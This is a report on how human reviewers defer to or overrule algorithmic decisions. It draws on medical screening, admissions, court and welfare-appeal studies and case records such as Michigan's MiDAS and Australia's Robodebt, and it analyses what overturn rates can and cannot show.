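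*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested how mammogram readers perform when an AI product misses a cancer. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later they read them again with a commercial AI product that marks suspicious areas. For the 14 cancers that the product failed to mark, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% to 39%. For the 14 healthy women whose mammograms it wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared more with the AI (39%) than without it (21%).

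So the readers seem to have deferred to the AI when it marked nothing, but not when it marked something. The product displayed a suspicion score with each mark, which may explain part of this. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the study, describes a healthy woman whose mammogram carried three marks scored between 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers picked out a suspicious area without the AI, and only two did with it. The low scores could well have reassured them. However, all the readers did the unaided round first, and if they generally recalled fewer women in the second round, that would also produce both changes.

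If the pattern is real, an appeal reviewer may be better at rejecting a false accusation than at noticing an entitlement that no program flagged, such as the extra payment for a carer in the benefit case.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on medical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) cautions against treating Dratsch's figures as estimates for real clinics. The AI was simulated, its error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. AI can help in ordinary screening, where errors are rarer. Sánchez cites a randomised trial of 105,934 Swedish women in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 for standard reading.

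The objection about error rates is weaker for appeals, because errors may well be at least as common in a reviewer's caseload as in Dratsch's test set. But an appeal reviewer can know this in advance, whereas Dratsch's radiologists had just watched the system get ten cases right in a row.

### Forensic examiners who verify a colleague's conclusion

Forensic laboratories often ask a second examiner to verify a colleague's work. Some verifiers know the first examiner's conclusion and others work blind, so researchers can measure how a prior decision affects a reviewer when no machine is involved.

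For firearms, *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* identifies only one empirical study of verification, based on real European casework. The odds that the second examiner would disagree were five times as high when that examiner was blind to the first conclusion. If informed verifiers disagreed in 2% of cases, blind ones would disagree in about 9%. Knowing the first conclusion had a larger effect when the first examiner had higher status, such as permission to testify in court. The correct answers in real casework are unknown, so some of the extra disagreements may have been the blind verifier's mistakes. The effect of status is harder to attribute to such mistakes, because the first examiner's rank should not change what the marks on a bullet look like.

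The same article describes an examiner who wrongly reported a match in a proficiency test. A colleague who knew this conclusion verified it and agreed without further discussion. The article argues that such verification is worse than ineffective when it gives the impression that two people reached the same answer independently. A letter telling an appellant that a second official has confirmed the decision can give the same impression.

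Independent checking also fails sometimes. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012) reports that examiners wrongly ruled out a match in 8.8% of comparisons in which both prints came from the same finger. When the same examiners saw the prints again months later, they repeated only about 30% of those errors. The study estimates that a different examiner, working independently, would corroborate 19% of the errors and contradict the rest.

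That 19% is a miss rate without any deference, so reviewers who upheld one wrong decision in five might not be deferring at all.

Blind checking worked well here partly because a few weak examiners made a disproportionate share of the errors, so a colleague chosen at random was likely to be better than the examiner who had made the error. It also worked because people are inconsistent, so a second examiner may not repeat the first one's error. An internal review that only reruns a fixed formula on the same data has neither advantage, because the formula repeats its errors.

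### Arbitration between a human reader and an AI

In the NHS breast-screening programme, two people read each mammogram, and an arbitration panel settles disagreements. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested how arbitration would work if an AI system built by Google replaced the second reader. Using the records of 50,000 women from two London screening centres, they had 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrate 8,732 cases. Each case carried the opinions of either two human readers or one human and the AI. Follow-up over 39 months showed which women had cancer.

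This is closer to an appeal than the other medical experiments are, because a decision has already been made, someone has often disagreed with it, and the arbitrators make the final decision.

The pairs readily overruled the AI when it had wrongly flagged a healthy woman, doing so in 2,307 of 3,124 such cases (74%). Final accuracy with the AI was no worse than with two human readers, although the AI sent more cases to arbitration.

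The pairs also overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had correctly flagged a woman with cancer. Screening had found 13 of these cancers at the time, and the other 80 were found later, through symptoms or at the next routine screen. The AI had flagged roughly 105 such later-found cancers in all, so the pairs dismissed about three-quarters of them. In this group of hard cases, they were about as likely to overrule the AI when it was right as when it was wrong. If a flag is treated as the decision under review, the miss rate was 26% and the false overturn rate about 76%. These add up to roughly 100%, as they would if the pairs had decided at random.

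That comparison is harsh on the arbitrators, because cancers found later are ones that the original screening did not act on, and many were barely visible. Experts had annotated 84 of the 93 wrongly overruled cases, and in 36 of these the AI had flagged the right woman but marked the wrong place. Still, the result shows that frequent overruling is poor evidence of good judgement.

The arbitrators could also compare a mammogram with the woman's previous one, which the AI does not analyse. Previous images were available in 75% of the wrongly overruled cases, compared with about half of all the cases that went to arbitration with an AI opinion. Warren and colleagues suggest that readers may have seen no change since the last image and dismissed the AI's flag. Extra evidence is the main thing an appellant brings, and here it may have led experts to overrule correct findings.

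Several features of the study would have reduced deference to the AI. The pairs looked at the images before they saw either verdict. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before, and in a survey afterwards 15 of 21 said they only "somewhat trusted" it. Overruling the AI often meant agreeing with a qualified colleague who had found nothing wrong, and an appellant's objection seldom carries as much authority as a colleague's opinion.

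### Two scores for the same college applicant

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran a field experiment on admissions decisions at a selective American university during the 2022 cycle. Officers read each application alongside a score from 1 to 10 predicting the applicant's chance of admission. The university used the scores to direct officers' attention, not to admit or reject anyone automatically.

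Lee and colleagues built two models with the same method and the same types of information, because giving some applicants deliberately worse scores would have been unethical. They trained one on the previous year's applicants and the other on the previous two years'. The models had similar overall accuracy but gave different scores to 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants (73.2%). Where the scores differed, the gap averaged about two points on the ten-point scale. The officers saw one model's score, chosen at random, without knowing which model had produced it.

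If officers deferred to the score, applicants who happened to be shown with the higher of their two scores should have been admitted more often. Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4% of those shown with the higher score and 4.0% of those shown with the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21), and it did not grow steadily as the gap between the scores widened. There was also no clear effect among applicants who scored 9 or 10 on at least one model.

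The experiment rules out effects larger than about one percentage point. But with an admission rate of 4%, one point would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter, so the experiment could have missed a modest amount of deference.

Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot tell whether officers ignored the score or used it while discounting small differences. Officers admitted far more of the applicants with high scores, but the same pattern would appear if every officer had ignored the score, because the models were trained on past decisions to predict such decisions. And because every application had a score, the experiment cannot show whether having one at all changed the officers' decisions.

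The study is still the best evidence here that experts can work with an algorithm without passing its arbitrary variation on to the people they judge. The experts had recommendation letters that the models lacked, authority to use their own judgement, and a score presented as a rough guide. An appeal reviewer may also have information the system lacked and the authority to disagree with it. But the system's output is usually not presented to the reviewer as a rough guide, because it has already become a decision, with a letter sent and perhaps a debt imposed.

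### An AI assistant for reviewing default judgments

Busy reviewers can approve nearly everything even when no algorithm has recommended approval. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant has not responded. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, and staff review as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in these cases each year. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the court's attorneys spend four minutes on each request, checking more than a dozen legal requirements in files that average 55 pages.

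Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to companies that buy unpaid debts. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a claim filed too late. They also found inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum awarded in 10% of cases, and errors that the plaintiff should have corrected first in 32%. In a random sample of 92 requests for judgment, six had defects serious enough to block it, but the court rejected none of the 92 for failing a requirement covered by the audit.

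The team then worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build a "Default Assistant". It uses a language model to check seven requirements, including whether the company has proved that it owns the debt. For each step, the software retrieves the pages that seem most relevant, extracts quotations and tables, and confirms that they appear in the original file. It then recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" with a short explanation. The reviewer can click on a quotation to see it highlighted on the original page.

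Worledge and colleagues tested the tool on 66 law students, who had 80 minutes of training and then up to ten minutes per case. Students were randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. Those with it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 26% faster. Much of the gain in accuracy came from approving sound paperwork that unaided students wrongly rejected. Students with the tool also caught 17 of 18 requests that did not match the original complaint, compared with 11 for unaided students. On the most serious defects, the figures were 9 of 11 with the tool and 8 of 11 without it, a difference too small to mean much.

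The students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes. They followed some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had judged correctly, but correct recommendations more often kept them from making errors. They were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, which suggests that they were not simply copying it, though these differences were not statistically significant.

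Court staff might rely on the tool more than the students did. The students had more than twice as much time per case, used the tool for a single session and worked from a checklist that isn't part of the court's standard procedure. Even the unaided students rejected more defective cases than the court had. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court and note that over-reliance or under-reliance could develop with long use.

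### When an AI writes the reviewer's summary

The Los Angeles tool raises a problem for appeals even where no AI made the original decision. If a language model prepares the reviewer's summary, the reviewer has a second machine output to assess, and the summary determines which parts of the file they read first.

Citations help readers check the statements in a summary. A student could check that a complaint gave 4 December 2022 as the date of the last payment, because the tool quoted the sentence. But the quotation wouldn't show whether the software had failed to retrieve another page, which might give a different date. The readers in Taib's study got worse at finding cancers that the AI had left unmarked, and a reviewer may also be less likely to find a document that a summary omits.

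In the benefit case, a summary might well lead with the address match, because the decision letter, the official's notes and the debt calculation all repeat it, while the tenancy agreement appears only once, as an attachment. A reviewer who trusted the summary could then uphold the decision without particularly trusting the matching program. This would resemble evidential dependence, except that the document the reviewer missed was in the file.

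The form of assistance probably matters too. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues (2024) in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting cut the time they needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting keeps all of the original text in front of the reader.

A draft decision would be riskier than a summary, because it contains a verdict as well as a selection of facts. If the draft upholds the original decision, a reviewer who disagrees must reject two conclusions and then write new reasons. None of these experiments tested draft decisions. The Los Angeles tool recommended an answer on each requirement and the student made the decision, which is probably better than giving a reviewer a finished letter to sign.

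### How far the results transfer to appeals

An appeal adds pressures to defer that many of these participants did not face. The firearms study suggests that knowing the first verdict discourages disagreement, especially when a senior person gave it. An internal reviewer may be similarly reluctant to contradict a system that head office chose and paid for. Workload adds to the pressure. Lee's admissions officers were also busy, but the Los Angeles attorneys had four minutes for 55 pages and could hardly have checked every requirement properly, even if they had distrusted every plaintiff.

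But an appeal also contains an objection. In Los Angeles, where almost nobody objected, the court rejected none of 92 requests, while the NHS arbitrators, who often had a colleague's dissent before them, overruled most of the AI's false alarms. The dissent can't be credited with the whole difference, because the arbitrators also had specialist training, a partner to discuss each case with and a procedure that made them look at the images first.

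An objection should help most when the reviewer would otherwise never look at the contrary evidence. A claimant who writes that her former partner left in March, and encloses his new tenancy agreement, shows the reviewer where to look. Nobody showed Taib's readers where to look when the AI left a cancer unmarked. The objection helps less if the reviewer reads the agreement and still finds the program more believable.

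New evidence makes it easier to justify overruling the system, but the NHS study suggests that such evidence can also mislead reviewers. The reviewer has to judge whether the new document addresses the system's reason for the decision. For example, a tenancy agreement that starts after the disputed period proves little, even if a sincere letter comes with it.

Much therefore depends on the quality of the appeal. Someone who writes only "this is wrong" gives the reviewer hardly more to check than a defendant who never replied, so the more worrying results probably apply best to that person. An appellant with an adviser and the right document is in a much stronger position. These are predictions, because none of these experiments gave reviewers the same disputed decision with and without the affected person's objection.

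## Override rates and appeal results from systems in use

Agencies that run algorithmic systems keep records of real decisions, which don't have the artificial stakes of an experiment. Some agencies record how often officials override the system when they first decide a case, and some record how many appeals succeed. Both figures are limited as measures of deference because the records seldom show which decisions were wrong.

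### Polish clerks who almost never changed a profile

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. People in the third profile could get very little. A clerk interviewed each person and chose answers from fixed lists, and the program added up points and proposed a profile. The clerk could change the profile before approving the decision. Mileszyk and Tarkowski (2020), in *Automating Society Report 2020*, cite official data showing that clerks changed it in less than 1% of cases. Another count was higher, but below 4%.

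Deference explains part of this. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) describes clerks who treated the computer as the ultimate decision maker. But in an official evaluation, 44% of job centre staff called the tool useless in their everyday work, so faith in the program cannot be the whole explanation. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska drew on interviews, documents and statistics and found that policy and the way job centres were organised helped explain why even staff who were critical of the algorithm hesitated to overrule it. Clerks also had to enter a justification only when they changed a profile, so agreeing was always less work.

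Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report that clerks also worked around the program without openly correcting it. A clerk who thought a man belonged in the second profile could record a more favourable answer about his willingness to retrain, and the program might then propose that profile. The official statistics would count that case as agreement, so they measure only open disagreement and can't show how often the program actually determined the profile.

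It is also unclear what counted as a wrong profile, because profiles reflected the ministry's budget as well as people's needs. The ministry had tuned the formula to put about 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others, and in 2015 it changed the targets to 70% and 15%. A clerk who moved many people into the second profile would have been undoing a policy choice, so part of the low override rate is closer to following instructions than to automation bias. The government scrapped the system in December 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, not a minister, should have specified the data the system used.

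### Hotline staff who saw miscalculated scores

A better test needs cases in which the system is known to have been wrong, and Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, accidentally provided such a test. Since 2016, staff on its child welfare hotline have seen a risk score when deciding whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. The score combines hundreds of pieces of administrative data, including criminal records and earlier contact with child welfare services. County guidelines strongly encourage an investigation when the score is very high, and staff need a supervisor's approval to decide against one.

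A software fault gave some calls the wrong score for a time. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) compares what staff did on those calls with what the correct score would have recommended. Staff decisions changed after the county introduced the tool, so staff were responding to it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

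This is good evidence that officials don't simply follow an algorithm's score. It doesn't show that they caught every mistake, and the conditions made mistakes easier to catch. Staff had heard the caller's account, which the score did not include, and they could look up the administrative records themselves. A careful reader can notice a fault that corrupts the score but leaves the records intact. If the records had been wrong, as when a bank account stays registered at a former partner's old address, the score would have matched the records staff saw.

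*Better Together?*, the randomised trial in another child protection service, found a similar result. The algorithm improved decisions even though workers did not follow its predictions mechanically. The paper attributes this partly to workers having information that the algorithm lacked, and partly to their knowing what went into its predictions. Appeal reviewers often have information that the algorithm lacked, at least when the appellant sends something new. They less often know what went into its predictions, since a decision letter may not even mention that a program was involved.

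### Judges and risk scores

American judges override algorithms much more often than Polish clerks do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on the risk scores that courts use in bail, sentencing and parole. The best evidence comes from the first randomised field trial, analysed in papers published in 2023 and 2025. The trial covered 1,891 cases. In some of them, judges saw the Public Safety Assessment, a score built from nine factors, and they followed its recommendation 70% of the time.

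As in the experiments, agreement with the score is only weak evidence that it influenced judges, because they would often have reached the same view without it. In the trial, how often judges wrongly detained or wrongly released people did not differ significantly between decisions made with the score and those made without it. The result held across gender and race.

The score may have had no average effect because its good and bad advice cancelled out. But there is some reason to think the judges were filtering the advice. One analysis of the trial found that the score's recommendations alone misclassified defendants more often than judges did without the score, mostly by recommending cash bail for people who didn't need it. If the judges given the score had deferred heavily to it, they should have made more errors than their colleagues, but they did not.

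Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They also cite a study of sentencing in Virginia in which the score's influence fell over time. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expected officials to defer more as they gained experience with an accurate system, but in Virginia experience seems to have had the opposite effect. One possible reason is that these scores are not very accurate. In a review of six pretrial tools, each had a 64% to 73% chance of ranking a randomly chosen person who went on to reoffend or miss court above one who did neither, compared with 50% for random guessing.

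Reviewers can override an algorithm often and still do it badly. In the Virginia study, judges departed from the score's advice in ways that favoured married or employed people and gave black defendants longer sentences. Another study in the review compared 62 bail judges and found that only some did better than the algorithm. The better judges were less likely to release people with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The weaker judges tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which hardly predicted misconduct. If a court published only an override rate, readers could not tell the two groups apart.

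A bail judge makes the first decision, usually with the defendant and lawyers in the room. The figures for appeals come from people deciding whether to undo an earlier decision.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). It looked for discrepancies between what claimants had reported and their employers' records. Until August 2015, it could also issue a finding of fraud with no human involvement. The claimant then had to repay the benefits, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount.

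Someone accused in this way could protest to the agency, where another official would reconsider the finding, and could then ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. They had 30 days to do so. Later lawsuits alleged that the agency had sent many notices to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer checked, and that some people learned of the accusation only when the state seized a tax refund or part of their wages. They also alleged that the system spread earnings evenly over weeks in which people had not worked. In 2019 a federal appeals court let claims over the lack of a fair hearing go ahead, but at that stage it had to assume that the allegations were true. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a separate class action, which also did not establish whether the allegations were true.

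The agency's own re-examination is a finding. By 2017 it had gone back over its fraud cases from the period, with these results.

| How the agency found fraud | Cases | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By the system alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

About 44,000 people had therefore been accused of fraud without good grounds. These figures are error rates because the agency reviewed the whole group, not only those who complained. A count of successful appeals could not have provided these rates, because it would have left out everyone who missed the deadline or gave up.

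The second row is directly relevant to deference because officials took some part in those cases and still made or approved a wrong finding in 44% of them. Their involvement cannot safely be credited with halving the error rate, because the agency did not allocate cases at random and those that reached a person may have been easier or better documented. Nor can all of the 44% safely be attributed to automation bias. An official who saw only the discrepancy the system had found and the claimant's failure to reply had little basis for a different view, and an error made for that reason would be evidential dependence.

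### Appeals against Medicare Advantage denials

Some reviewers, at the other extreme, reverse most of the decisions they see. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide Medicare, the American public health cover for older and disabled people, often require approval before they pay for treatment. According to figures published by the health policy organisation KFF in January 2025, insurers refused 3.2 million requests for approval in full or in part in 2023, or 6.4% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, roughly 370,000, and the insurers overturned 81.7% of the refusals that were appealed, at least in part.

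The first reviewer works for the insurer but must have taken no part in the refusal, and must be a doctor if the dispute is about medical need. If that reviewer upholds the refusal, the insurer has to send the case to an independent contractor. Internal reviewers are evidently willing to overturn their employer's refusals.

KFF's figures cover all refusals and do not separate those in which an algorithm played a part. A reversal also does not necessarily mean that the first decision was unreasonable, because a doctor's office may have left out a scan and sent it with the appeal. The high rate may also reflect who appeals more than how reviewers decide. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department reported on a sample of refusals that large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Doctors and coding experts examined the files and found that 13% of the refused requests met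 Medicare's rules. If about one refusal in eight is wrong and four in five appeals succeed, people with good cases must be far more likely to appeal, or to have somebody do it for them.

In 2023, successful appeals amounted to 9.6% of all refusals, close to the inspector general's 13%. The years and definitions differ, so subtracting one figure from the other would not show how many people were wrongly refused and never got redress. But the comparison shows how an overturn rate above 80% can coexist with a much lower error rate.

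In November 2023, the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home. The complaint alleges that the program has an error rate of over 90% because more than 90% of the refusals that patients appeal are reversed. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and about 180 reversals, which would not establish the error rate among the other 99,800 refusals. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. In February 2025, a judge allowed part of the case to continue without ruling on whether the allegations were true.

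### Administrative review at the UK Home Office

The British immigration system shows how much can depend on what an agency counts as a successful appeal. The Immigration Act 2014 cut the number of types of immigration decision that people could appeal to a tribunal from 17 to four. It replaced many of the other appeals with an £80 administrative review, in which another Home Office official checks the refusal for "caseworking errors". Human caseworkers make most of these errors, so the system illustrates how internal review works but does not test deference to an algorithm.

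*An inspection of Administrative Reviews* (Tuckett, 2026) reports on an inspection carried out from April to August 2025 under David Bolt, the previous chief inspector of borders. Ministers had promised review results within 28 days, but the Home Office abandoned that standard in 2021 and now warns applicants that a review can take 12 months or more. Reviews of decisions made at the border are usually still quick. Bolt concluded that delay had become a bigger concern than the original worries about whether internal reviewers were independent and competent. Even when the reviewer finds the error, the correction comes too late to be an effective remedy.

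The immigration rules allow four results. The reviewer can withdraw the decision, in which case the Home Office reconsiders the application and may refuse it again. Otherwise the decision stands, and the reviewer can keep all the reasons for it, drop some of them, or add new ones. For example, if a caseworker refused a student because her bank statement was missing, the reviewer might find the statement in the file but uphold the refusal because the balance was too low. The reviewer has disagreed with the caseworker on the only point in dispute, but the statistics would record an unsuccessful review, just as they would if the reviewer had upheld the decision without opening the file. The student can apply for a second review of the new reason without paying again.

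Long waits also affect the figures by changing which reviews reach a decision. The Home Office treats a review as withdrawn if the applicant leaves the country, asks for their passport back in order to travel, or makes a fresh application. Over 12 months many people will do one of these things, so the reviews that are decided come from people who are willing to wait or have no other option. Applicants with strong cases may well be among the first to make a fresh application.

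Someone suggested to the inspectors that the overturn rate indicates the quality of the original decisions. Bolt accepted this only if somebody checks the quality of the reviews themselves and dissatisfied applicants think a review is worth having. The first condition concerns reviewers' errors, and the second affects which decisions get reviewed. An agency would need to meet the same conditions before using its overturn rate to show that its reviewers were independent.

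### Four years of Australian tribunal results

Australian tribunal records contain a longer series of figures. Someone who disputes a decision by Services Australia, which pays social security benefits, must first seek internal review. An authorised review officer who took no part in the original decision can change or replace it. If the person is still dissatisfied, they can go to the tribunal, which was the Administrative Appeals Tribunal until October 2024. The Administrative Review Council's 2025 issues paper, *Social security inquiry*, reports outcomes at the tribunal's first tier.

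| Year | Reviews received | Decisions changed | Changed as a share of received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020-21 | 8,831 | 2,028 | 23% |
| 2021-22 | 6,694 | 1,770 | 26% |
| 2022-23 | 7,433 | 1,954 | 26% |
| 2023-24 | 4,741 | 2,333 | 49% |

Two factors explain at least part of the jump in the last row, so the tribunal may not have become much more willing to overturn decisions.

Until 7 December 2020, Services Australia used a method called income apportionment to calculate benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but a payslip often covered parts of two benefit fortnights, so the agency divided the pay between them in proportion to the number of days in each. A cleaner who earned $900 in the first week of a pay period and nothing in the second might have $450 counted in each of two benefit fortnights, even if her roster showed that she had earned it all in one. The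 practice was later found to be unlawful, and Services Australia said in its 2023-24 annual report that the tribunal had made "a number of decisions" about it that year.

A ruling like that makes a whole batch of decisions wrong at once, as the tribunal's earlier rulings on Robodebt had done. If 30 of every 100 appellants had debts calculated by apportionment, and the tribunal changed all of those decisions and 26% of the others, the previous year's rate, it would change 48 decisions in 100. The 30 is invented, and nobody can work out the true figure from the published tables, but the example shows that the rate could nearly double even if the tribunal treated all other cases as before.

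The other explanation is that the percentages compare decisions changed during a year with reviews received in that year, and these are partly different cases. At the second tier in 2021-22, for example, the tribunal received 28 applications from the government but changed 33 decisions on such applications. In 2023-24, first-tier reviews received fell by 36%, while decisions changed rose by only 19%. If the tribunal had received as many reviews as the year before, the same 2,333 changes would have been 31% of reviews received.

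Across its wider first-tier caseload, the tribunal finished 10,400 cases in 2023-24 and received only 8,740, so it was working through older ones. If payment disputes moved at the same pace as the rest, the tribunal changed the decision in about 29% of those it finished in 2022-23 and 41% in 2023-24. That rise is still large, but little more than half the size of the one in the table.

All 2,333 decisions had been through internal review before the tribunal changed them, but the review officers were not necessarily at fault. If the agency's policy was to apportion income, an officer who followed it would have repeated the mistake however carefully they read the payslips, which would be instructed deference. In other cases, the person may have given the tribunal a document that the officer never saw. The tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions, so outsiders cannot sort the changes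 by cause.

The tribunal's figures also don't show what share of errors the review officers caught. Services Australia publishes no data on how many people apply for internal review, how long the reviews take or how they turn out. If the officers had already corrected 20,000 wrong decisions in the same period, the 2,333 that the tribunal changed would suggest that internal review catches most errors. If they had corrected only 500, it would be catching few of them.

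### Two reviewers with the same overturn rate

The overturn rate mixes together the miss rate *m*, the false overturn rate *f* and the share of appealed decisions that are wrong, *p*:

overturn rate = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

If an agency publishes only the left-hand side of the equation, readers can't solve for the three unknowns on the right. Deference affects *m*, but a change in *p* can completely offset its effect on the published figure.

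In the earlier example of 390 imaginary appeals, 200 were against wrong decisions. A somewhat deferential reviewer might overturn 120 of those, along with 10 of the 190 correct decisions, for a total of 130. A reviewer who never makes a mistake would also overturn 130 at an agency where only 130 of the 390 appeals were against wrong decisions.

| | Deferential reviewer | Perfect reviewer |
|---|---|---|
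| Wrong decisions among 390 appeals | 200 | 130 |
| Wrong decisions overturned | 120 | 130 |
| Correct decisions overturned | 10 | 0 |
| Overturn rate | 33% | 33% |
| Wrong decisions upheld | 80 | 0 |

Both overturn 130 decisions and uphold 260, but the miss rate is 40% for one and zero for the other, so the 33% overturn rate can't distinguish them. Tracking that rate over time doesn't help much either, because *p* shifts whenever the agency changes its software, raises a fee or loses a court case.

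Of the 260 files each reviewer upheld, the deferential reviewer's include 80 wrong decisions, about 31%, and the perfect reviewer's include none. If independent experts re-decided 50 upheld files chosen at random from each reviewer, they would find on average about 15 errors in the deferential reviewer's sample and none in the perfect reviewer's. Checking some of the overturned files as well would give the false overturn rate, which is 10 in 190 for the deferential reviewer. Audits of this kind can measure the miss rate directly, but few agencies do them.

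Those experts would have to contact the appellant or obtain the underlying records, at least for part of the sample. If the tenancy agreement never reached the reviewer, it won't be in the original file, and experts who rely on the file alone will confirm the mistake.

Results from the next level of appeal are a substitute that is easier to obtain but weaker. In 2023-24 the Australian tribunal's second tier received 858 cases and changed 278 decisions, or 32%. But it saw only first-tier decisions that someone had appealed again, so this figure is subject to the same selection bias as the first-tier figure it is supposed to check.

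An agency could also assign appeals to its reviewers at random, so that each gets roughly the same share of wrong decisions. If one reviewer then overturned 15% and another 45%, differences in the cases could not explain the gap, but the agency would have to check the files to see which reviewer was more accurate. Recording why each decision changed would help identify the cause. If nearly all reversals follow a new document, that suggests the original files contain too little information. If reviewers rarely reverse a decision based on the papers the agency already had, either those papers contain few visible errors or the reviewers are not looking for them, and the re-decided sample would show which.

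## Robodebt: what internal reviewers and the tribunal did

An overturn rate is weak evidence about deference when nobody knows how many of the appealed decisions were wrong. One large group of Australian welfare debts is an exception. Between 2015 and 2019 the Department of Human Services (now Services Australia) used tax records to estimate what people had earned while on benefits, and billed those whose reports did not match. This method was unlawful. Australians called the scheme Robodebt. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people.

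Terry Carney, an emeritus professor of law, heard some of the appeals as a tribunal member and became one of the scheme's best-known critics, so he is not a neutral source. But the public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes agreed with him about the method. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, which summarises the inquiry's findings, reports that the method neither produced accurate results nor complied with the Social Security Act.

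Nearly all the appealed debts contained the same error, so the share that tribunal members rejected approximates how often they caught the error.

### A year's pay divided by 26

Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, but the tax office usually held only the total an employer had reported for the whole period of a job. The department divided that total by the number of fortnights in the period and treated the result as the person's income in each one. This method, called income averaging, was much cruder than the income apportionment described earlier, which divided up a single payslip.

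Suppose a kitchen hand earns $800 in each of 13 fortnights and then loses his job. He spends the next 13 fortnights on Newstart, the main unemployment benefit at the time, and correctly reports that he is earning nothing. His employer tells the tax office that it paid him $10,400 over the full financial year.

| Fortnights | Actual pay | Pay after averaging | On Newstart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 13 | $800 | $400 | No |
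| 14 to 26 | $0 | $400 | Yes |

This example treats the income test of late 2016 as a free allowance of $104 a fortnight, with payments cut by 50 cents for each dollar earned between $104 and $254 and 60 cents for each dollar above that. Someone who earned $400 a fortnight would lose $75 plus $87.60, or $162.60. Over 13 fortnights, the kitchen hand therefore appears to have received $2,113.80 too much, even though every report he made was true. The department also assumed that the overpayment was the person's fault and added a 10% "recovery fee", which brings his bill to $2,325.18.

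The false debt depends on the dates the employer gave. If the employer had reported that the job ended in December, dividing the worker's pay in the same way would have given $800 for each fortnight he worked and nothing afterwards, as he had told the department.

Robodebt did not involve machine learning. Carney thinks it a stretch even to call it automated decision-making, because it mostly removed the human investigation from an existing data-matching process. Kyrou (2024) explains in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that, in the older process, a compliance officer reviewed the files with the largest discrepancies and often asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the department gave people an income figure and left them to disprove it.

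Carney (2018) reports in *Robo-Debt Illegality* that only 7% of discrepancies had previously led to a debt. This shows how much the investigation had been filtering out before the department dropped it. However, the figure partly reflects how few files officers investigated, so it does not establish that the people in the other 93% of cases owed nothing.

Carney argues that a welfare debt exists only if a provision of the Social Security Act creates it, and the relevant provision requires a difference between what a person received and what they were entitled to. The Act sets that entitlement for each fortnight. The department must therefore produce some evidence of what the person earned in the particular fortnights, and under a 1984 Federal Court ruling, there is no debt if it produces none. An average doesn't provide that evidence unless the person's pay never changed. Carney compares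 averaging to working out how much rain fell in one fortnight by dividing the year's rainfall by 26.

Carney's published lecture *Australian Social Services Scandals* (2026) cites the department's own data as showing that fewer than one client in ten had a stable fortnightly income.

### From the first letter to the tribunal's second tier

The kitchen hand would first have received a request to explain the discrepancy. If he did not reply, or his explanation did not satisfy the department, it assumed he had been overpaid. Payslips could be hard to find because some debts went back to 2010 and some employers had closed or refused to help. Carney writes that many people simply paid because they assumed the agency must know what it was doing, which means that people who might have appealed also deferred to the agency.

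People could appeal only against a formal decision. Carney says the department deliberately refused to make one, or delayed it when people pressed for it, so that they had to keep arguing with the agency or give up.

At the time, internal review had two steps. The first was a reassessment by the original decision-maker, which the department required although no statute did. Because the computer had often raised the debt without human involvement, this reassessment may have been the first time an official examined the case. The second step was a review by an authorised review officer, which the law required before an appeal to the tribunal.

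At the tribunal's first-tier hearings, a member questioned the applicant in private, usually with nobody from the department present. The tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions. Either side could then ask for a fresh review at the second tier, where both had to appear and decisions were usually public.

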